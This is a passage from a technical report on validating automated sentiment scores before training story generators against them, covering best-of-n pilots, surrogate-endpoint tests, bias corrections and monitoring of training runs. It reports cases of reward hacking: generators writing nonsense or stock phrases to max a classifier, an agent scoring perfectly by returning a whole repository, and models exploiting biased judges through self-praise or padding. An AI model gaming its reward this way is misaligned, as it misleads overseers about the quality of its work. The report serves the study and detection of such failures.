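In the experiments, the highest gold score each proxy could achieve rose slowly with the number of comparisons, M, growing roughly in line with √log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. The pattern held even when noise changed a third of the labels. With the smallest proxy, however, the data could not distinguish √log M from log M, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve.

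Aouad and colleagues located each peak by looking at the gold score, which a team without human ratings can't do. They did not test human preferences or generators whose weights change, and leave both to future work. Their limit also assumes that the comparisons are about the right target, even if the labels are noisy. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews violates that assumption. Ten million more reviews would make it better at recognising favourable reviews, but might not make it a better reward for happy stories.

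Other recent experiments still use a model instead of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trained its gold model on human preferences about summaries and chatbot answers. The gold model agreed with 75.2% of the human choices in a validation set. Some of the disagreement must come from inconsistency among the people, but the rest is error in the gold model, which the experiment treats as the truth.

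### When the classifier is the truth by definition

In their sentiment test, Rafailov and colleagues had a generator write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which were the first 2 to 8 tokens of IMDb film reviews. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier then labelled all six pairs per opening, producing 150,000 preferences. The researchers trained generators on these preferences and measured success with the same classifier, which they treated as the true reward.

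In the first equation, this sets human positivity equal to the score, so the error is zero for every text. If a generator learned to write the same glowing stock phrase for every opening, the experiment would count as a complete success. The nonsense from Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalised run would also count as 99.97% positive, and only its high KL divergence would suggest a problem.

Later papers use the same setup. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), a sentiment classifier creates the preference pairs and also provides the "ground truth" for evaluation. *SparsePO* (2024) compares training methods by plotting a classifier's reward against KL divergence. Some methods move further from the base model and get higher rewards than those that stay close to it. The plot cannot show whether the extra reward came from more positive reviews or from learning more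 quickly which text the classifier scores highly.

These experiments can still detect one kind of overoptimisation. If the generator trains against a second reward model, fitted to the classifier's preferences, researchers can check whether the classifier's score rises along with the reward model's. This follows the design of Gao and colleagues, with the classifier as the gold model. It cannot show whether the classifier agrees with readers.

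Checking with a different sentiment classifier is of limited help because it may share the first one's errors. For example, two classifiers trained on reviews could both score approval as happiness, and a generator that exploits this error would score well on both. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a reason their own results might not transfer to people.

Rafailov and colleagues switched to a larger classifier because they found the default one's rewards "somewhat inaccurate". They evidently compared those rewards with some other standard, perhaps by reading some of the output and disagreeing with the scores. The paper reports no ratings from that check, so readers cannot tell from it how accurate the larger classifier was.

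## How to validate a sentiment score before optimising against it

A team can learn a lot about how well a scorer would work as a reward by having people rate the stories that the scorer ranks highest. The team should run the cheapest checks first, so that it can reject a bad scorer before paying for a training run.

### Fix the target and the pass marks

The team starts by writing the sentence it hopes to publish, such as "Readers rate the endings of the tuned model's stories at least half a point higher on a 7-point scale than those of the base model's stories." Writing this sentence forces the team to choose the raters' question, the scale and the smallest worthwhile gain. If the team cannot agree on a sentence, or raters disagree when they try the question on 20 stories, the project should stop until the question is fixed.

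The team then writes down which statistics it will use and what values count as a pass, before anyone sees a rating. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that analysts who choose these afterwards can change the statistic, the sample or the threshold until a failing measure looks sound.

The target also suggests how good the scorer has to be. If scores and marks are roughly normally distributed, keeping the highest-scoring of n continuations raises readers' average mark by:

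gain = r × SD × m(n)

Here r is the correlation between scores and marks among continuations of the same opening, and SD is the standard deviation of human positivity among them. m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.34 for n = 64. If the SD is 1 mark, a half-mark gain at n = 64 needs a correlation of at least 0.21. A pass threshold of 0.3 leaves some margin. A scorer with a correlation of 0.3 picks the more positive of two continuations about 60% of the time.

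### Label ordinary stories

The team now has three people rate each of 200 base-model stories, four for each of 50 openings. This gives 300 pairs of stories that share an opening, enough to estimate pairwise accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. The team immediately repairs or replaces any scorer whose pairwise accuracy is below 60%.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a scorer will be accurate on the high-scoring stories that training will favour, but the sample is enough to rule out very poor scorers and to measure how consistent the raters are.

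### Run a best-of-n pilot

For each of 100 new openings, the base model writes 256 continuations and the scorer scores them all. The team selects the first continuation, then the highest-scoring of the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and all 256. The same continuation is often selected more than once, so this yields about four different continuations per opening, or about 400 in total. Raters judge them in random order without knowing how the team chose them.

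These invented results are for two scorers that both have a within-opening correlation of 0.5 on ordinary stories:

| Stories drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Mark predicted from the correlation | Mark with scorer A | Mark with scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

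The team plots readers' average mark against the average score, with one point for each n. If the scorer is a classifier, the plot should use logits, because the probabilities will all be close to 1. Scorer A's points keep rising almost as predicted, but scorer B's turn down after n = 16, so B gives its highest scores to stories that readers like less. If differences between paired marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, the team can use 100 openings to measure a change between two values of n to within about 0.3 marks. B's fall from 4.7 to 4.1 is too large to be explained by chance.

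The base-model correlation could not distinguish between these scorers, because it mostly reflects ordinary stories. The pilot tests whether human positivity marks keep rising as selection gets stronger. The project should stop if the marks fall as n grows, if they rise by less than half a mark by n = 64, or if raters find the selected stories less coherent.

A scorer like B may still be useful without training. Best-of-16 would produce stories 0.7 marks happier than the base model's, but it would require generating sixteen stories for each one kept.

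### What the pilot misses

Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment generator move 10 nats of KL divergence from its base model, while best-of-16 sampling moves about 1.8. By the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, best-of-n sampling needs an n of about 60,000 to reach 10 nats. For 100 openings, that means generating six million stories.

Even at the same KL divergence, best-of-n sampling and training can put different pressure on the scorer. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any text by at most n. Suppose the base model writes a certain stock phrase once in a million stories, and the scorer always ranks stories with that phrase first. Under best-of-256, the phrase appears in at most 0.026% of the kept stories, so a pilot with 100 openings has only about a 2.5% chance of showing it. Training has no such cap, so a tuned model could write the phrase in half its stories at a KL divergence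 of 6.2 nats, well within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

Reinforcement learning raises the score less per nat of KL divergence than best-of-n does, so a run at 10 nats may have raised the score less than best-of-60,000 would, even though their divergences are about the same.

The average score is a useful second guide, because once training lifts it above the best-of-256 average, the generator is outside the range of scores that the pilot tested. The pilot also selects from the base model's own stories, separately for each opening, so it gives little warning that training might make every story end the same way, such as with a wedding.

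### Read the highest-scoring texts

After the pilot, the team has 25,600 scored stories. Reading the 50 highest-scoring ones takes about two hours and may reveal a pattern that isn't visible in the averages, such as a stock phrase or a cheerful narrator describing a disaster.

The team should also ask what a text with a perfect score would look like. Jarmak describes a coding benchmark that rewarded agents for the share of relevant material they returned, so an agent could score 1.0 by returning the whole repository. Jarmak withdrew the reward after one day. A scorer that counts happy words is just as easy to exploit, and someone on the team can probably write a text with a perfect score in a minute.

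A short training run without a KL penalty is another way to find such texts. The output may well be nonsense, as it was for Ziegler and colleagues, but it shows which features the scorer overrates without paying any raters. A generator trained with the penalty may not exploit the same weaknesses, however.

### Repair or replace the scorer

The team can fix some faults directly, for example by scoring each sentence separately or telling a prompted model to judge the ending. It can also fine-tune a classifier on the ratings it has collected. In either case it needs a new pilot with new openings and new ratings, because a scorer adjusted to fit one set of ratings will look more accurate on that set than it is on other text.

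There should also be a limit on the number of attempts. If a bad scorer has a 5% chance of passing a pilot by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five bad scorers will pass.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a simple protection for prompted scorers that check a list of criteria. At each training step they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. On science questions, this raised the average score given by a stronger judge late in training by up to 7 percentage points, but hardly changed the best scores reached. Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak, so a team that stops training near the peak would need it less.

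### Train briefly and collect fresh labels

Once a scorer passes the pilot, the team trains two generators with different random seeds and saves each one when it reaches 2, 5 and 10 nats. Raters then mark stories that the six saved generators and the base model wrote from the same 75 openings. If the raters' marks fall while the automated score rises, the full run should not start.

A fixed KL penalty coefficient, β, will not reliably put the generators at chosen distances from the base model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds could end at quite different divergences, so they raised β when the generator was too far away and lowered it when it was too close.

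Good evidence from coding supports using more than one seed. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes and recorded the step at which at least half of the answers exploited one. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach that step sooner. The learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of answers per task all affected when models reached it, so a trial run should copy the settings of the full run. Predictions of the median step in five runs, based on five other complete runs with identical settings, were still off by 24% on average.

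Deng and colleagues cut that error to 11% with a simulator fitted to ten runs of a much smaller model. The simulator needs an automatic detector for each loophole, but a story team usually does not know in advance which loopholes its generator will exploit. The results have not been checked against human raters.

A short trial run can also end before the generator starts exploiting the score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a language-model judge towards one feature, such as self-praise. The generator learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. A 200-step trial would have caught only three of the six.

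Wang and colleagues also found that, within each of their two datasets, the generator exploited a feature sooner if it had appeared more often in good answers early in training. If that holds for stories, a generator should learn to add surplus cheerful words before it exploits stranger errors, because cheerful words already go with happy plots. However, six runs are too few to rely on this pattern.

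### A test borrowed from medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem. Trials that wait to see whether patients survive are slow, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, instead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the two must be related. The most demanding criterion is that, among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome must not depend on the treatment.

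For stories, this means that two stories with the same score should be equally happy on average, whichever generator wrote them. The team can test this on the stories from its short runs by fitting:

mark = a + b × score + c × tuned

The variable "tuned" is 1 for the tuned model's stories and 0 for the base model's. If the criterion holds, c is zero. A negative c means the scorer overrates the tuned model's stories.

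The invented example from the start of the report fails badly. A line through the base model's three stories predicts a mark of 7.2 at the tuned model's average score of 0.98. That prediction is above the top of the scale, but readers gave the tuned model's stories a mark of 3.

The two sets of scores may hardly overlap, and then c depends on extending the base model's line far beyond its data, as it does here. The pilot's best-of-256 winners help because they are base-model stories with unusually high scores. The team should have raters mark some of them again alongside the tuned model's stories. The team should also report the interval for c, because a value near zero in a small sample doesn't prove that the criterion holds.

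Trusting a correlation can also do harm in medicine. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats die more often than others, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose results appeared in 1991, compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to treatment. Among patients on the drugs, 63 of 755 died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

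Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome by another route, just as training might raise a sentiment score and also make the stories incoherent. It can also happen when something else affects both measurements, as when a cheerful opening raises both sentiment scores and human marks. A third possible cause is that the treatment improves the surrogate mainly in patients who gain nothing from the improvement, much as a generator might add happy words where they make no difference to readers.

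A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another, so medical researchers prefer evidence from many trials that measure the effect on both the surrogate and the outcome. Similarly, a sentiment scorer that remains valid under one training method needs to be checked again before the team uses another.

### Which checks predict the result of training?

Research on reward models comes closest to this evidence from many trials. Researchers score many reward models on a benchmark that measures how often each one picks the best of two or more answers. They then train generators against these reward models and check whether higher benchmark scores predicted better generators. This evidence concerns general answer quality, not positivity.

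Accuracy on a benchmark has been an unreliable guide to the results of optimising against a score. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained generators against 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the generators' results, whereas their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained over 60%.

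*R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy on one benchmark and performance after training, and 0.95 for a stricter measure that also required logical consistency. The reward models' accuracies ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which lowers any correlation, so accuracy may predict performance better among models whose accuracies differ more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark predicts results under best-of-n and reinforcement learning much better than other benchmarks do. Each of the three papers favours a measure it introduced, so these results need independent confirmation. They are consistent with the advice to test a scorer on the same kind of text and the same question as the training task.

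*RewardBench 2* (2025) is relevant to best-of-n pilots because it reports results under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Its table includes eight strong "on-policy" reward models, roughly meaning that they share their origins with the generator. Across these eight, benchmark scores correlate at 0.35 with best-of-n results and at −0.22 with results after reinforcement learning. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 55.5, produced the best generator after training.

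The best-of-n results did not predict the reinforcement-learning results either, with a correlation of 0.01. However, the eight trained generators all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and differences that small may be mostly noise, so pilots can still be useful. They are more useful for rejecting a bad scorer than for choosing between good ones. The low correlation is also a reason to keep the short training runs.

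### Monitor the full run

During the full run, the team needs to check the generator's output with a measure it isn't being trained to raise. The cheapest option is a second scorer that plays no part in the reward. Yang and colleagues trained a generator on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, grade a set of test answers. The average score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept climbing to 72%.

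Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias could not produce this pattern, because the bias would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the generator changes, and they had no human ratings to check this. For a story team, a fall in the second score is therefore a good reason to pause, but a rise is weaker evidence because both scorers may overrate the same texts.

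The second scorer should measure something different from the first. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. One of their warning measures also depended mostly on length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, near its maximum, while the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. Most answers no longer ended with the required "yes" or "no". They had grown to the length limit, which may have cut off the final line, but Sahoo and Shenk could not rule out that the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer. A story generator that reaches its length limit could also lose its endings, so the team should record each story's length and whether it finishes.

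Sahoo and Shenk also propose tracking the rolling correlation between the reward and the true result over the latest 128 outputs. A fall towards zero is meant to show that the reward no longer predicts the true result. In their experiment the correlation stayed near zero for most of the run, so a check before training might have revealed the same problem.

With 128 outputs, chance alone can also move a correlation by about 0.17 in either direction. The correlation can fall simply because every story now scores close to the maximum, and it can stay high while readers' average mark drops, as in the report's opening example.

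Their "regret gap" deals with the drop in the average:

regret gap = rise in reward − α × rise in true result

The factor α converts the true result to the reward's scale. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first tenth of training, because they assume that the reward and the true result still move together then. But on a test set of 84 questions, accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476, within that period. A story team would do better to estimate α from its pilot.

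Sahoo and Shenk tested both measures in a single run against an answer key, which is free to consult. Nobody has shown that either measure works with human ratings, which are noisier and too expensive to collect for every output.

Jarmak recommends monitoring how closely a score tracks independent judgements, and treating a weaker relationship as a fault even if the score is rising. Jarmak advises then using the score only for diagnosis until the relationship has been re-established, because setting a new threshold would not restore the evidence for the score. This is engineering advice that has had little testing, and Jarmak's own automatic version of the check has never run on live data.

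To apply the advice, a team training a story generator has to keep the same openings and have the current generator write new stories from them. The team would learn nothing about the effect of training by rating the old stories again, because neither those stories nor the scorer has changed.

Human labels should be collected in batches, for example at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting labels continuously while the generator trained, and often noticed drops in label quality only after a run had finished. They concluded that batches would be easier to manage. Their labelling format suits monitoring because labellers saw two continuations from the base model and two from the current generator, so their choices showed how often they preferred the current generator's text.

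The team should also compare stories from different points in training side by side. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent search training records for the start of reward hacking by comparing early and late outputs. The best version of the agent came within 20 steps of the start on average, while monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six cases. They set the reference starting points with numerical thresholds, and five of them audited those points without seeing the answers. This came closer to human checking than the other 2026 proposals did.

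A stopping rule needs numerical thresholds. With 75 openings per batch and the same standard deviation of 1.5 marks, the team might stop if readers' average score falls more than 0.4 marks below the best earlier batch. This rule would trigger by chance in about 1% of comparisons where nothing had changed, and would detect a true fall of half a mark about 72% of the time. The team should also stop if two batches in a row bring no gain, or if coherence drops by half a mark.

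After stopping, the team returns to the saved generator with the highest average mark. This is a small best-of-n selection, so it also favours errors that raise the marks. If four saved generators are equally good and each average has an independent error of 0.17 marks, the winner will look about 0.18 marks better than it is. The final comparison therefore needs new openings and new ratings.

### A labelling budget

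If a rater takes two minutes to read a story of about 250 words and judge its positivity and coherence, and rating costs $20 an hour including fees, each rating costs about 67 cents.

| Stage | Stories | Raters per story | Ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of the question | 20 | 5 | 100 | $67 |
| Ordinary base-model stories | 200 | 3 | 600 | $400 |
| Best-of-n pilot | 400 | 2 | 800 | $533 |
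| Two short runs, three saved generators each, plus the base model | 525 | 2 | 1,050 | $700 |
| Four batches during the full run, half of each from the base model | 600 | 2 | 1,200 | $800 |
| Final comparison on 150 new openings | 300 | 2 | 600 | $400 |
| Total | 2,045 | | 4,350 | $2,900 |

A scorer that fails the pilot costs $1,000 in ratings, and each repaired version adds $533. A team with less money should cut the 200 ordinary stories first, because the pilot includes 100 base-model stories chosen without regard to score. It should cut the final comparison last, because the claim about readers depends on it.

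The team could instead spend the money on training a reward model from human choices. Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 choices, each among four continuations of only 24 tokens. With 250-word stories, the same number of choices would mean reading 20,000 stories, nearly five times as much reading as the whole validation budget covers. The new reward model would also need its own pilot.

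## What disagreement does to a claim of improved alignment

Papers sometimes treat a higher sentiment score as evidence of better alignment, meaning that the generator now behaves more as people want it to. That is true only if readers find the new stories more positive and people wanted more positive stories. Disagreement between the scorer and human raters casts doubt on the first condition. The second would need separate evidence even if the scorer were perfect, because sentiment scores don't measure what people want.

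### How much of a gain is real

The change in the average sentiment score equals the change in average human-rated positivity plus the change in the scorer's bias, which is its mean signed error. This bias therefore distorts the reported gain only if it changes during training.

Many papers report the share of texts that a classifier labels positive. That share can have a changing bias even if the classifier works equally well on both models. Suppose the share rises from 60% to 85%. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of happy stories that it labels positive, is 0.9. Its specificity, the share of other stories that it labels not positive, is 0.8. Some positive labels are correct and some are mistakes, so:

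p = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Here p is the share that the classifier labels positive, and t is the share that readers would call positive. Solving for t gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.40/0.70 = 57% for the base model and 0.65/0.70 = 93% for the tuned model. Readers would see a gain of 36 points, while the classifier shows 25. The classifier slightly overrates the base model because it mislabels some of that model's many unhappy stories as positive. It underrates the tuned model because that model writes more happy stories, some of which the classifier misses. The classifier's gain equals the true gain multiplied by Youden's J, the denominator of the formula, which is 0.7 here.

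Stable error rates therefore make a reported gain too small, which is a fairly harmless fault. Training can also change the error rates, however. A scorer that counts cheerful words may reject most of the base model's unhappy stories but accept the tuned model's, once the generator has learned to put cheerful words in everything. This table keeps the sensitivity at 0.9 and varies the specificity on the tuned model's stories:

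| Specificity on the tuned model | Share readers would call positive | Change in human positivity | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 93% | +36 points | −11 points |
| 0.40 | 83% | +26 points | −1 point |
| About 0.22 | 57% | 0 | +25 points |
| 0.18 | 38% | −20 points | +45 points |

The classifier's figures are 60% and 85% in every row. Halving the specificity happens to leave the reported gain about right. At a specificity of 0.22, the whole gain is bias, and at 0.18, the same figures mean that training made the stories much less positive. Measuring a specificity this low to within 0.02 would take about 1,500 labelled unhappy stories, so a team with a classifier this poor cannot use the formula to correct its result.

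### Correcting the estimate with human labels

A team that has human marks for a sample of each model's stories can measure the bias for each model and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for averages. The team scores a large number of stories, N, and has people mark a smaller number, n, which it also scores:

corrected average = average score of the N stories − average of (score − mark) over the n stories

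95% interval = corrected average ± 1.96 × √[V(score − mark)/n + V(score)/N]

V stands for variance, and the marks are on the scorer's scale. The method works with any scorer, however bad, but the marked stories must be a random sample of what that generator writes. If the team deliberately marked extra high-scoring stories, it has to give those stories less weight.

In this invented example, each model has 5,000 scored stories and 200 marked stories. For the base model, the standard deviation is 0.15 for the errors and 0.20 for the scores. For the tuned model, it is 0.18 for the errors and 0.10 for the scores.

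| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of 5,000 stories | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average of score minus mark, 200 stories | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Corrected average | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 95% interval | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.66 |

The sentiment score rose by 0.40, but human-rated positivity rose by only 0.15 (interval 0.12 to 0.18, if the two samples are independent). The remaining 0.25 is a change in the score's bias. On a 7-point scale, the real gain is 0.9 points rather than 2.4, which is still worth reporting.

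The automated scores make this estimate only modestly more precise. If the marks have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 200 marks alone would put each average within 0.028. Adding the 5,000 scores reduces that to 0.022 for the base model and 0.025 for the tuned model. The scores help less with the tuned model because they bunch near the maximum and no longer separate its stories well.

With a poor enough scorer, the original formula can even give a wider interval than the human marks alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this with an adjustable weight, λ:

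corrected average = average mark of the n stories + λ × (average score of the N stories − average score of the n stories)

Setting λ to 0 removes the scorer from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With the best λ and a very large N, the interval is √(1 − r²) times as wide as one from human marks alone, where r is the correlation between scores and marks on that generator's stories. At r = 0.5, 200 marks combined with the scores give an interval about as wide as 267 marks alone would. A sentiment scorer is therefore unlikely to replace many raters in the final comparison.

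The Rogan–Gladen correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels it relies on would give by themselves. In the row of the first table with a specificity of 0.40, human labels on 200 random stories from the tuned model would give the share of positive stories to within about 5 points, without the classifier. If the team instead used those labels to estimate the classifier's error rates, and then corrected the share it classified as positive in a huge sample, the estimate would be accurate only to within about 16 points, according to the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The paper's formulas also imply that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can be more precise than human labels alone.

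Rogan–Gladen is attractive because a team can reuse the correction. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the share of positive texts changes between the labelled set and the new one, provided that the error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference lacks this property, so it needs new labels for every generator. With Rogan–Gladen, a story team could label the base model's stories, estimate the error rates once, and apply them to the tuned model. In the first table, however, this gives an estimate of 93% whatever the true share of positive stories is.

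### How the corrections have performed

Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on language models that judge chatbot answers, where "positive" means correct or preferred. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge to estimate how often six chatbots beat others in votes by human users. They measured the judge's error rates on a random 10% of each chatbot's comparisons, then used them to estimate the human win rate on the rest. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error close to zero for all six chatbots. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges tested was accurate enough on this task for the correction to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

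Because each chatbot had its own labels, that experiment does not show what happens when a team borrows a correction from another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that answered exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. Two language models acted as judges, and these are their estimates of Gemma's lead, in points:

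| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One Rogan–Gladen correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| A separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and applying the same correction to both models made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. In both cases the 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have seen no sign of the error. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead. These problems arose because the judges were much less accurate on Gemma's answers (Youden's J of 0.09 and 0.18) than on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

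Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead of 6 to 9 points. When J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

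In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a routine check to test whether a conversion from a cheap judge's scores to an expensive judge's scores holds across chatbots. They fit the conversion on one chatbot's answers. For every other chatbot, they get expensive scores for a small sample and test whether the conversion's average error is zero. The conversion passed for three chatbots and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on average. All the chatbots received the same prompts, so the failure came entirely from the change in answers. A team tuning a story generator could do the same by fitting the conversion on the base model's stories and testing it on the tuned model's. But the expensive judge was GPT-5 and nobody compared the results with human ratings, so the experiments show only that the check can detect a mismatch between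 two automated judges.

Two other papers from 2026 show when the Rogan–Gladen correction matters and when it fails. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those values, the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged but reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of the few positive labels are mistakes. The paper reports raw and corrected rates side by side, so readers can see the correction's effect. On one dataset, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. A tuned model that writes hardly any unhappy stories would likewise leave a team with too few examples to estimate specificity reliably.

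### What positivity leaves out

Even if careful ratings confirm that readers find the stories happier, the generator may have become worse at what people use it for, because those who ask for stories usually want more than happiness. This differs from a benchmark whose stated goal is positive film reviews, where more positive text is an improvement by definition.

Suppose 70 of 100 users don't specify a mood, 20 ask for a sad story and 10 ask for a frightening one. A generator that always writes happy stories will score high on positivity but won't give 30 users what they asked for. Raters who see only the story can't notice this, so the team has to show them the request and ask how well the story fits it. Even for the other 70 users, a happier story may not be a better one. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that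 generated stories already cluster at high positivity and low emotional intensity compared with human writing, and that human-written stories still do better on originality and surprise. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in generated science fiction mostly have positive relationships, with little of the drama found in human stories. Letting things go wrong for the characters more often might improve such stories more than making them happier would.

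Making a chatbot's tone more pleasant can also make it less honest. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies to be warmer without changing their content, then fine-tuned five language models on them. On factual and medical questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. When the user stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points. Two models fine-tuned on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the errors.

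That study concerns warmth, which only partly overlaps with positivity, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained on examples instead of rewarding a score. Most stories also have no correct answer. The study is still relevant to a story team because an automated warmth measure rose steadily during training and did not reflect the extra errors. If the same generator also summarises news or answers questions, the team should test those tasks separately before calling it better aligned.

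Generated stories can also lack variety. *Style over Story* (2025) summarises several studies in which generated stories repeated plot elements, even across different models. Training on positivity could make this worse, as in the anecdote about stories that all ended at a wedding. A team can check for this by showing raters ten stories at a time and asking how many have essentially the same plot.

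### Agreement with a reward model

A team might try to cover these other qualities with a general reward model for chatbot answers. But reward models also respond to the positivity of individual words, so if the tuned model's stories score higher on both the reward model and the sentiment scorer, the two results are not fully separate evidence.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies (up to about 256,000) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words received higher rewards than negative ones on both of the sentiment word lists used to classify the tokens. In eight of the ten models, reward also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

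Giving positive words higher rewards is mostly good judgement for that question, since "love" is a better answer than "murderers". When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words received the higher rewards, so reward models do not prefer cheerful words in every context. But a request for a good story may resemble the positive question, in which case cheerful words could raise both the reward and the sentiment score. These tests used single words, so the size of the effect on whole stories is unknown, but the possibility is reason enough not to count the reward model as independent support.

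The team can test for this by having the reward model score both models' responses to requests for sad stories. If it rates the tuned model's cheerful responses above the base model's sad ones, its preference for the tuned model on other requests is weak evidence of quality. Higher scores for the sad responses would be more reassuring, but the reward model could still be biased towards cheerful words when the request leaves the mood open.

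Adding more reward models may not help much. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama leaned towards words about agency, and those built on Gemma towards words about communion, or connection with others. These leanings came from the underlying language models and faded only gradually during reward training, so two reward models built on the same language model may agree because they share a bias. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories with a known preference. The models did much worse when the preferred story was human-written and the other was generated than when both were generated. If reward models favour typical machine prose, they could also favour whichever of the team's two generators writes more of it.

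The same problem arises with images. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of image generators, Yan and Cheng (2026) warn that evaluation metrics may share assumptions with the training objective, so both can improve without people seeing any improvement.

### The case for reporting only the score

The case for skipping human ratings is respectable. Automated scores cost almost nothing, and anyone with the same classifier and stories can reproduce them exactly. Human ratings are noisy and depend on the raters, the instructions and the other stories in the batch. Even a moderately biased scorer should rank two systems correctly when the gap between them is large.

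*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) supports part of this argument. It treats human judgements as unbiased but highly variable, and automated metrics as biased but much less variable. In machine translation, metrics picked the better of two systems more accurately than human judgements did when those judgements were few or the systems were close in quality.

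This finding supports using metrics for small gaps, whereas the usual defence of metrics relies on large gaps, which are cheap to confirm with human ratings. If the tuned model's stories really are one mark happier and paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, about 20 openings give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With one rater per story, that is 40 ratings, or $27 at the rates in the labelling budget, so cost is a weak reason for a team claiming a large improvement to skip them.

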